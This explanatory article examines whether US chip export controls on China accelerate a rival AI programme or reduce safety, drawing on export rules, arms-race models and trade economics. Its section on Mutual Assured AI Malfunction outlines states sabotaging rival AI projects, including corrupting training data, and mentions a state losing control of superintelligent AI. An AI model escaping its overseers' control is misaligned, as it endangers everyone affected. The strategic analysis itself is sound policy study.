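# Compute restrictions and the AI race: do limits on chips speed up rival programmes and make development less safe?

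## What are compute restrictions, and why might they feed a race?

Compute restrictions are legal limits on a state's access to the computing power needed for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They apply to the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, to the tools and parts used to make them, and, more recently, to renting time on such chips in another country's data centres. The United States has written most of the restrictions now in force, mainly against China. The Netherlands and Japan have added their own restrictions on chipmaking machines.

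American officials defend the limits on grounds of national security. Critics think the limits may backfire. A state that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, they argue, and it may develop powerful AI sooner and be less willing to spend time testing it than if trade had stayed open. This argument contains several claims that can be true or false independently, and assessing each one requires some knowledge of the hardware and of what the US government has restricted.

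### Why AI needs compute

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. To train a large language model, a developer feeds it trillions of fragments of text and repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and the largest models take more than 10^25 such operations. Producing one answer with the finished model takes far less work, but a popular service produces a great many answers. More training compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models. Better algorithms and data also help and can make up for some of the missing compute, which is one reason a chip shortage slows a developer without stopping it.

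An ordinary processor handles a few varied calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs thousands of identical simple ones at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, rates such chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives TPP as twice the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can make per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can make about 990 trillion such steps a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP, counted in trillions, is 990 × 2 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The newer B200 scores 36,000.

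TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but runs large models faster because it has more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data quickly enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. The links matter because thousands of chips have to work together on one model. American regulators have at different times set limits on arithmetic, memory and links.

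### Where a government can cut the supply

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but own no chip factories. Nvidia's H200 is made by TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A government can therefore forbid the designer to sell to a country, or forbid the factory to make chips for that country's own designers, such as Huawei and Cambricon in China. The United States does both. It reaches factories abroad through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that chip factories and packaging firms should make on their customers.

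Factories in turn depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the newest kind, EUV, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Older DUV machines can still print fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. Even Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run paper that otherwise reports steady progress along the supply chain, quotes an industry expert who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck. HBM is another bottleneck, because two South Korean firms and one American firm have made nearly all of it.

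The data centres that house the finished chips also matter, because a developer in Beijing can rent chips in another country and train a model on them there.

The effect of a restriction depends heavily on which of these points it hits. A ban on selling finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers who used to buy from Nvidia, while a ban on selling lithography machines or HBM deprives those chipmakers of what they need to serve them. The first kind of ban can therefore help a state's indigenous programme, its effort to produce at home what it can no longer buy, while the second hinders it. Washington has pursued both at once, so anyone who claims that "the controls" sped up or slowed down China's chip industry should specify which controls they mean.

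### American policy since 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022, which set the pattern for later ones, required licences to sell China the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), their aim was to hold back China's military modernisation. The rules covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and in its links to other chips, so Nvidia promptly brought out versions for China with slower links.

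On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test of links between chips. It now restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", which relates computing power to the area of the chip. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. The 2023 rules also covered companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needed a licence just as its parent did. In the same package BIS asked for public comment on the risks of rented computing power, three years before it acted on them.

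On 2 December 2024, US controls shifted their focus to parts and machines. BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need special licences. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) gives the purpose as further impairing China's ability to produce advanced chips, so by then China's domestic chip programme was itself a target.

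In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, exempted 18 allies and partners, capped how much many other countries could receive, and placed controls on the weights (the trained internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

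The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China repeatedly in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, which has modest processing power but ample memory, to comply with the 2023 export limits. The administration blocked H20 sales in April, then let them resume that summer after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China.

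The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that promise into law on 15 January 2026. It moved applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 to customers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, falls just under the limit. A maker could sell China no more than half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States, an American laboratory had to test samples, and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users. Over the six months to May 2026 the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Beijing let in few of the H200s. Nvidia said on 17 November that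 it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips had remained banned throughout.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Renting chips had meanwhile become the obvious way around the restrictions. The October 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not make clear whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing time to a Chinese client. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips.

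The rule on remote access that BIS released on 16 November 2026 targets this trade. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or some twenty other countries under American arms embargoes access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, while the clusters that train frontier models hold tens of thousands of chips or more. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. It is also odd, given that the same government had licensed the direct sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese buyers in the preceding months.

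The obligation does not end at delivery. If a foreign data centre takes on a large Chinese client after its chips are installed, that change of use itself requires a licence, and centres that already serve such clients must obtain one within 90 days of the rule's effective date if they want to go on doing so. A data centre that cannot or will not give enough information about its customers puts the seller on notice, and the seller must presume the worst until it clears the matter up. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the other provisions:

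- Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now takes a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American and the supplier files monthly reports.
- Chip factories lose several ways of showing that a chip designed by a Chinese firm falls outside the controls.
- Data centres may still rent to Chinese firms for systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter notifies BIS.
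- The AI Diffusion Rule, unenforced since May 2025, formally disappears.

The rule covers exports, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese firm from renting chips that stay in Virginia or Texas. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its remit, and it had backed a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate such sales. Congress has not passed the bill, as WilmerHale points out, but BIS has gone ahead with the rule.

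The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already objected and threatened countermeasures. The meeting did not publicly change anything on chips, and Beijing's account of it left out chip controls, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and Trump suggested in a television interview that week that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

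Congress, by contrast, is moving to tighten restrictions. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills, which are not yet law, to the annual defence legislation. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking in advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking tools.

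### Three claims inside one worry

The fear that all this feeds a race is not confined to outsiders. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials in Washington seem to have approved the H200 partly because they thought that some access to American chips would slow China's drive to replace them. Spelled out in full, the worry has three parts:

1. **Effort.** Restriction makes the restricted state put more money, talent and political will into its own chips.
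2. **Speed.** That extra effort brings the state to some capability earlier than open trade would have.
3. **Safety.** The resulting pressure makes the laggard (the competitor behind), the leader, or both take less care over dangerous systems.

The effort claim can be true even if the speed claim is false. Governments can pour money into an industry and get little for it, particularly if they need a machine that nobody will sell them. Even if the effort succeeds on its own terms, the state's AI developers may be worse off than they would have been with Nvidia's chips. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects something like this from the November rule. He told Pak, in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that more expensive computing power will slow innovation in Chinese AI firms, while Chinese chipmakers gain the whole domestic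 market.

Faster chip development also doesn't necessarily make AI development less safe. A state might get good domestic chips years ahead of schedule and still test its models as carefully as before. In September 2026, with most of the controls still in place, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). The announcement is weak evidence that either government is actually being careful, but it shows that rivalry over chips need not rule out talks on safety.

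Even if one of the three claims is false, the others may still be true. Suppose the restrictions work and China falls further behind. Its developers may then skip tests to catch up. In that case, the restrictions would have made development less safe without speeding up China's programme. Even good evidence about how fast China builds chips therefore cannot show whether its developers are taking less care.

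### What "acceleration" can mean

In much of the public argument, people use "accelerate" for at least three different things: more spending on chips, earlier domestic chips, and earlier AI. More spending is an input, and doesn't by itself bring chips or AI sooner. The other two count as acceleration if they happen sooner than they would have without the restriction, but one can speed up while the other slows down. For example, the Global Times article on the November rule quotes analysts who expect a faster shift to domestic chips, and also relays a forecast that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

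Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Let the table give the total compute available to a restricted state each year, in arbitrary units.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Restriction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

Compared with open trade, restriction delays a weaker AI system that needs 6 units from year 3 to year 4, but brings forward a stronger one that needs 11 units from year 6 to year 5. If the domestic industry grows more slowly than these figures assume, supply under restriction never overtakes supply under open trade, and the policy only causes delay. Whether the restrictions accelerated China therefore depends on the capability and the date, and a verdict that is correct for 2026 may be wrong for 2032.

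Defenders of the restrictions argue that advanced chips are the ingredient China finds hardest to replace, so cutting off access slows Chinese AI by more than any domestic programme can offset in the years that matter. They say the longer lead gives American developers and their government time they would not have in a close race to test powerful systems and fix the problems they find.

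## Is competition over AI chips like a Cold War arms race?

Competition over AI chips resembles the Cold War arms race in some ways, but a chip ban reduces what a rival has, whereas the superpowers competed by adding to their own arsenals. Critics of compute restrictions warn of an arms race, while American officials who want to stay ahead like to recall that their country won the space race. The nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-known case of two rivals spurring each other on, so it is a natural guide to what restricting chips might provoke.

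### What drove the nuclear competition

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British and German navies before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy too, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. Two states that arm purely for protection can still frighten each other into arming more.

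Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, put this process into two equations after serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out, with x and y standing for the arms of countries A and B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which A's arms are growing. On the right are three influences on it:

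- **ky** is A's reaction to B's arms. The larger k is, the more strongly A responds.
- **ax** is fatigue. The more arms A already has, the more their cost holds back further growth.
- **g** is grievance, a constant hostility that would make A arm even if B had nothing.

The second equation does the same for B, with its own reaction l, fatigue b and grievance h. The outcome depends on whether reaction or fatigue is stronger. Suppose the two countries are identical, with a and b equal to 1 and g and h equal to 10. If k and l are 0.5, both sides settle at 20 units of arms, because 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If k and l are 1.2, both arsenals grow faster and faster. In general, the race settles if ab is larger than kl.

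Richardson thought the rapid growth of military spending between 1908 and 1914 supported his model. But spending can grow just as fast if each country's generals and arms makers push for more regardless of what other countries do, and some scholars think this is mostly what happens. Smith reports that surveys of the research find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most from 1962 to 1997, until the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. The same doubt applies to chips. In 2017, five years before the American chip restrictions of October 2022, China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some of its effort would therefore have come without the restrictions.

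Governments also react to their beliefs about a rival's arms (y in Richardson's model), which can be badly wrong. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies expected it to have perhaps 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap". In 1961 the agencies' estimates of Soviet launchers still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to an official letter in the State Department's historical records. That September they made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50. The United States actually had more missiles than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake by boasting of missiles they did not have,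 and Lyndon Johnson admitted in 1967 that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

### Why a refusal to sell can look like a threat

Richardson's equations have no term for denial. An arms build-up raises the builder's own x, whereas a chip ban is an attempt to hold down the rival's y directly. It is easy enough to add one. Let R be the strength of the restriction, c the capability that each unit of restriction takes from B, and s the extra capability that B builds because the restriction has alarmed it. Then B's equation becomes:

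dy/dt = lx − by + h − cR + sR

If c is larger than s, B ends up weaker than under open trade, however angry it is, and A has less to react to. If s is larger, the restriction has backfired. This comparison doesn't settle the argument, but it makes clear that critics have to show that B's alarm produces more capability than the restriction removes, not only that B is alarmed.

A country that cannot buy advanced chips may have reason for alarm even though it faces no new weapon. Jervis argues that states that are not self-sufficient must worry about whether supplies will continue in wartime, and he counts this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. No authority above the states can guarantee those supplies. China is in this position with advanced chips, and a later decision to sell doesn't remove the worry, because Washington can reverse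 its policy again, as it did twice over the H20 chip in 2025.

Between 2022 and 2024, the US government's stated aims for chip restrictions widened from China's military to include its chip industry, and the Chinese government can reasonably take that as a plan to keep the whole country behind.

China has also kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy the H200. The government seems to fear dependence on American chips more than a shortage of chips. It might have backed its own chipmakers without any American ban, although the earlier bans may well have caused this fear.

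### China's answer in rare earths

If denying chips to China works like an arms build-up, China should respond, and its controls on minerals are the clearest test of whether it does. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radio chips. Its restrictions on gallium took effect in August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rules. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* describes gallium and germanium as the first high-tech metals in the tit-for-tat over semiconductors. China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in December 2024, the same month that the US Bureau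 of Industry and Security put controls on high-bandwidth memory. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The next rounds fit the arms-race comparison less well. China's controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 followed Trump's tariffs, not a chip rule. In October it extended its rules to technology in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Trump responded by threatening a 100% import duty and a ban on critical software. A few weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea, and both governments backed down for a year. China suspended the October rules. The United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its own controls to foreign subsidiaries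 half-owned by firms on the Entity List, as the law firm Clark Hill explains in *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

So China does respond to chip controls, at least some of the time. But it responded by restricting its own exports, and the exchange ended in a bargain, whereas in Richardson's runaway case each response would have been larger than the last. The bargain has held fairly well. On 24 November 2026, eight days after BIS released its rule on rented compute, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months, according to Voice of America, although exporters still need licences and the ban on supplying the American military remains.

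The episode also put Western governments in the position of the restricted state, and they responded as critics of chip controls predict, by funding new refineries and trying to restart dormant production sites. Tom's Hardware reported in late 2025 that nobody expected any of these to reach scale within a year. This supports the claim that restrictions increase a state's effort to build its own supply, but suggests that the effort is slow to produce results. It has no bearing on whether China got better AI any sooner.

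### Where chips and missiles differ

Unlike nuclear warheads, AI chips have many uses. The chips in a Chinese data centre may be recommending videos or planning supply routes for the army, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage and when states can distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Chips make that distinction difficult. A chip ban also causes wider resentment because it affects hospitals and carmakers as well as the military. Transformer reports that China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, so it is likely to see a ban as holding back the whole economy.

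Governments ordered and owned the missiles in the Cold War, whereas most AI is built by private companies, whose interests often differ from their governments'. Nvidia, for example, would like to sell more to China. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses there, says that Chinese developers compete with one another far more than they coordinate against the United States, and that neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. Richardson's model describes this competition poorly because it treats A and B as each having a single will. The Chinese state can still intervene when it wants to, and Graylin says it has pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

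Satellites settled the debate over the missile gap because launchers were large and few enough to count. Software is much harder to count, and it spreads. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rival too. They allow for exceptions such as EUV lithography and stealth aircraft, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and unwritten know-how.

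Advanced chips belong largely with those exceptions. They are physical, roughly countable and slow to copy, so they are the part of AI most like missiles and the obvious thing to restrict. But a long lead in chips may produce only a short lead in models. Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two to three months while the controls were tightening. The forecast relayed by Global Times points the other way. Such disagreements are hard to resolve because a lead in models can't be checked by photographing launchers, and this leaves room for another false alarm like the Cold War "missile gap".

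Arbel and Tokson also object that AI has no finish line. That is a fair criticism of the word "race", but it doesn't distinguish AI from the Cold War, because arms races never had a finish line either. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the competition continued for four more decades. AI might conceivably be different if systems become good enough to improve themselves, since a small lead could then compound until nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. But if hardware is the bottleneck, whoever controls the best chips has strong influence over the pace of AI development, as defenders of the restrictions have argued.

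The largest difference is probably what each side thinks it could win. Once both superpowers had large arsenals, neither could expect a first strike to prevent retaliation, and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences to keep it that way. In AI, some people still hope for dominance. According to Transformer, the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This would be a lasting lead for whoever first builds AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If a rival could win such a lead, restraint looks dangerous. Jervis recalls that opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America was safe enough to survive coming second, while supporters thought coming second would almost certainly be catastrophic. Anyone who takes the supporters' view of AI will find it hard to accept a delay for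 safety testing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, propose that states rely on mutual vulnerability instead of hoping for dominance. They build on mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state dares to make an all-out bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) because its rivals would wreck the project.

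Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligent AI and kept control of it would have its rivals at its mercy, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it is finished. They can begin by spying, then corrupt the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, they can attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Defending against this is impractical, because building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, and they want governments to stabilise it by making clear what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

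The main difficulty with MAIM is deciding which training runs would justify sabotage. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but nobody has defined what counts as a bid for dominance in AI, and from outside, such a training run might look much like one for office software. A government that guesses wrong will have attacked a commercial data centre, and its rival must then decide whether they are at war. During the missile gap scare, the estimates of 1958 would have given an American president with a policy like MAIM grounds to sabotage Soviet missile bases that had never been built. Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to be stabilising, but Arbel and Tokson warn that a state that thinks its rival is about to get a superweapon may strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Inspections would reduce the guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site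 without revealing its secrets, but they call the idea speculative.

MAIM is also hard to combine with cutting off a major rival's access to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want to control chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. They think that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right, a restriction that opens up a large American lead gives China a reason to sabotage American AI projects.

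### Is there a race at all?

American leaders in both parties describe AI competition as a race. The Trump administration opens its AI Action Plan by announcing a race for global dominance, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will fall behind everywhere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson collect these statements to criticise them, but the statements are good evidence of how one side sees the contest.

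The evidence about Beijing is thinner. It includes the goal Beijing set in 2017 and the five-year plan published in March 2026, which mentions exploring paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI.

Transformer argues that technology companies have promoted the race because it serves them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing claimed that it would let China take the lead. Anthropic cites the race in favour of tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology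 to the world. Transformer discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, focuses on getting AI into use across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute for one large project.

The lobbyists' record tells us little about China, because a story that suits them can still be true. China's policy documents are better evidence, but the chip restrictions may have influenced them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in the Transformer article that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's preference for adoption might therefore weaken if chips became plentiful. But Matt Sheehan of the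 Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds the AI+ plan very much in line with how the Communist Party thought about AI six years earlier, before the controls began. On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, but the idea that its government is leading a dash for superintelligence is mostly an American inference.

A largely one-sided race could still do damage. During the Cold War, the United States built missiles to close a gap that did not exist. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create the rivalry it describes, because each side takes the other's investment as proof of a race. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there pointed out that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

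## How could being denied chips make a state build them faster?

A chip ban takes computing power away from a rival, so it can speed the rival up only if people there respond in ways that more than make up for the loss. The rival's chipmakers might sell more, its engineers might learn more, or its government might spend more than under open trade. Economists have studied most of these responses in other industries and measured some of them in Chinese firms that lost access to American goods. But the ban also slows engineers down by cutting them off from equipment and colleagues they were learning from.

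### Customers with nowhere else to go

A new chipmaker's hardest problem is often finding buyers. Few developers want to train a model on an unproven chip when they can buy Nvidia's better ones, so the newcomer earns little and hears about few of the faults it needs to fix. If a ban cuts off Nvidia's chips, developers have to buy the domestic chip despite its faults, and their money pays for the next version.

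*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how Chinese companies shifted towards domestic chips. For decades Beijing pressed them to buy Chinese chips, and they mostly resisted because foreign ones were better. After 2022 they had to plan for losing access to foreign chips, and they moved orders to domestic suppliers. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, names Huawei as the main winner, since it no longer has to beat Nvidia to win Chinese customers. Firms sheltered from foreign competition can become complacent, although Huawei still has several Chinese competitors.

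Larger orders should also make chips cheaper to produce, because factories find and fix problems as they go. Economists call this learning by doing. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and found that costs fell by an average of about 20% each time a firm doubled the total number of chips it had ever made. At that rate, a firm that increases its total output tenfold cuts its cost per chip by a little more than half.

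The benefit of experience carries over poorly to newer products. Irwin and Klenow found only weak signs that experience with one generation helped with the next, and only in two of the seven generations. This matters for CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that has expanded very quickly. Geopolitical Monitor expects scale and learning to help it with ordinary memory, but says that moving to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is harder.

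### Scarcity changes what is worth inventing

When an input becomes scarce, researchers have more reason to look for ways to use less of it or replace it. Economists call this directed technical change. Its direction depends on how easily buyers can switch to other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of an input rises by a factor of p relative to other inputs, relative spending on it changes by a factor of p^(1−σ).

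Suppose the price of an input quadruples. If σ is 0.5, buyers use half as much of it relative to other inputs but spend twice as much on it, so an invention that saves a tenth of it is worth about twice as much as before. If σ is 2, buyers switch to other inputs so readily that relative spending on it falls to a quarter of its earlier level, leaving little to save. Scarcity therefore encourages inventions that save an input mainly when that input is hard to replace.

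China unintentionally tested how export restrictions affect innovation abroad when it restricted rare-earth exports in 2010. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge of patents outside China for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. Industries that relied heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. In the paper's economic model, the restriction does serious damage while technology stays fixed, but new inventions later offset nearly all of it.

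But even in this favourable case, the model leaves the rest of the world slightly worse off than under free trade. The inventors in Japan, Europe and America also had normal access to everything except rare earths, whereas China has lost access to chips, tools and memory together. The nearest AI equivalent to a motor that needs less rare earth is a training method that needs less compute, which does not help a factory make better chips.

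Chinese firms faced something closer to a chip ban in 2007, when the United States restricted certain exports that might help China's military. Officials had proposed 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that had imported goods still on the list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, following both groups to 2013. Relative to the second group, the first group increased its research spending by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. Among domestic suppliers of the restricted goods, related patent applications rose by 361%, although only about 2% of these suppliers had been filing any such application in a typical year.

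This is the best evidence that denial stimulates innovation, though it has weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues match each restricted firm to a similar unrestricted one, the rise in patents is still statistically significant, but the rise in research spending is not. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 invoices, so some firms may be in the sample because they innovated after the rule and won customers that way. The restricted firms' sales also fell by 3.4%. More patents show that firms tried harder, which supports the effort claim, but it is unclear whether they had better products any sooner.

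### When dependence becomes a security problem

Governments often neglect a domestic industry while imports are cheap and reliable. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Beijing used to put most of its chip money into factories because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and that it now spends heavily on research as well. Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020) similarly found that one state fund had put 65% of its early spending into chip factories and only 8% into tools and materials.

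The national chip fund has also grown, raising 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. The first round came eight years before the 2022 restrictions, so the restrictions can explain only part of the increase. ITIF, the think tank that Castro heads, receives some of its funding from corporations and opposes broad chip bans.

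An alarmed government can also change the rules for companies. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, a December 2025 policy requires Chinese chip factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Such a rule guarantees sales for Chinese toolmakers but may force factories to use worse machines. Liu and colleagues found that private firms accounted for most of the response to the 2007 rule, so state money may matter less than its size suggests.

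Frequent policy changes can also push buyers towards domestic chipmakers, even while sales are legal. A company that builds a data centre around Nvidia's chips also writes its software for them, and will want replacements and upgrades for years. After Washington's reversals over the H20, buyers held back when the H200 became available under licence in early 2026 because they could not tell which licence applications would succeed, according to Geopolitical Monitor. Castro adds that Chinese agencies have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased the rules. A government that bans chips and later relents may therefore permanently lose some customers to domestic makers, and gain only the compute it withheld while the ban lasted.

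### What a ban takes away

Chip factories consist largely of imported machinery. Khan and Flynn estimate that equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building one, and in 2020 companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the world market for it. Extra orders therefore do little to help a factory that cannot buy the machines to fill them. CSIS thinks the controls have spurred China's efforts, but accepts that the restrictions on chipmaking tools have so far kept Chinese factories from going much beyond the 7-nanometre generation of chips.

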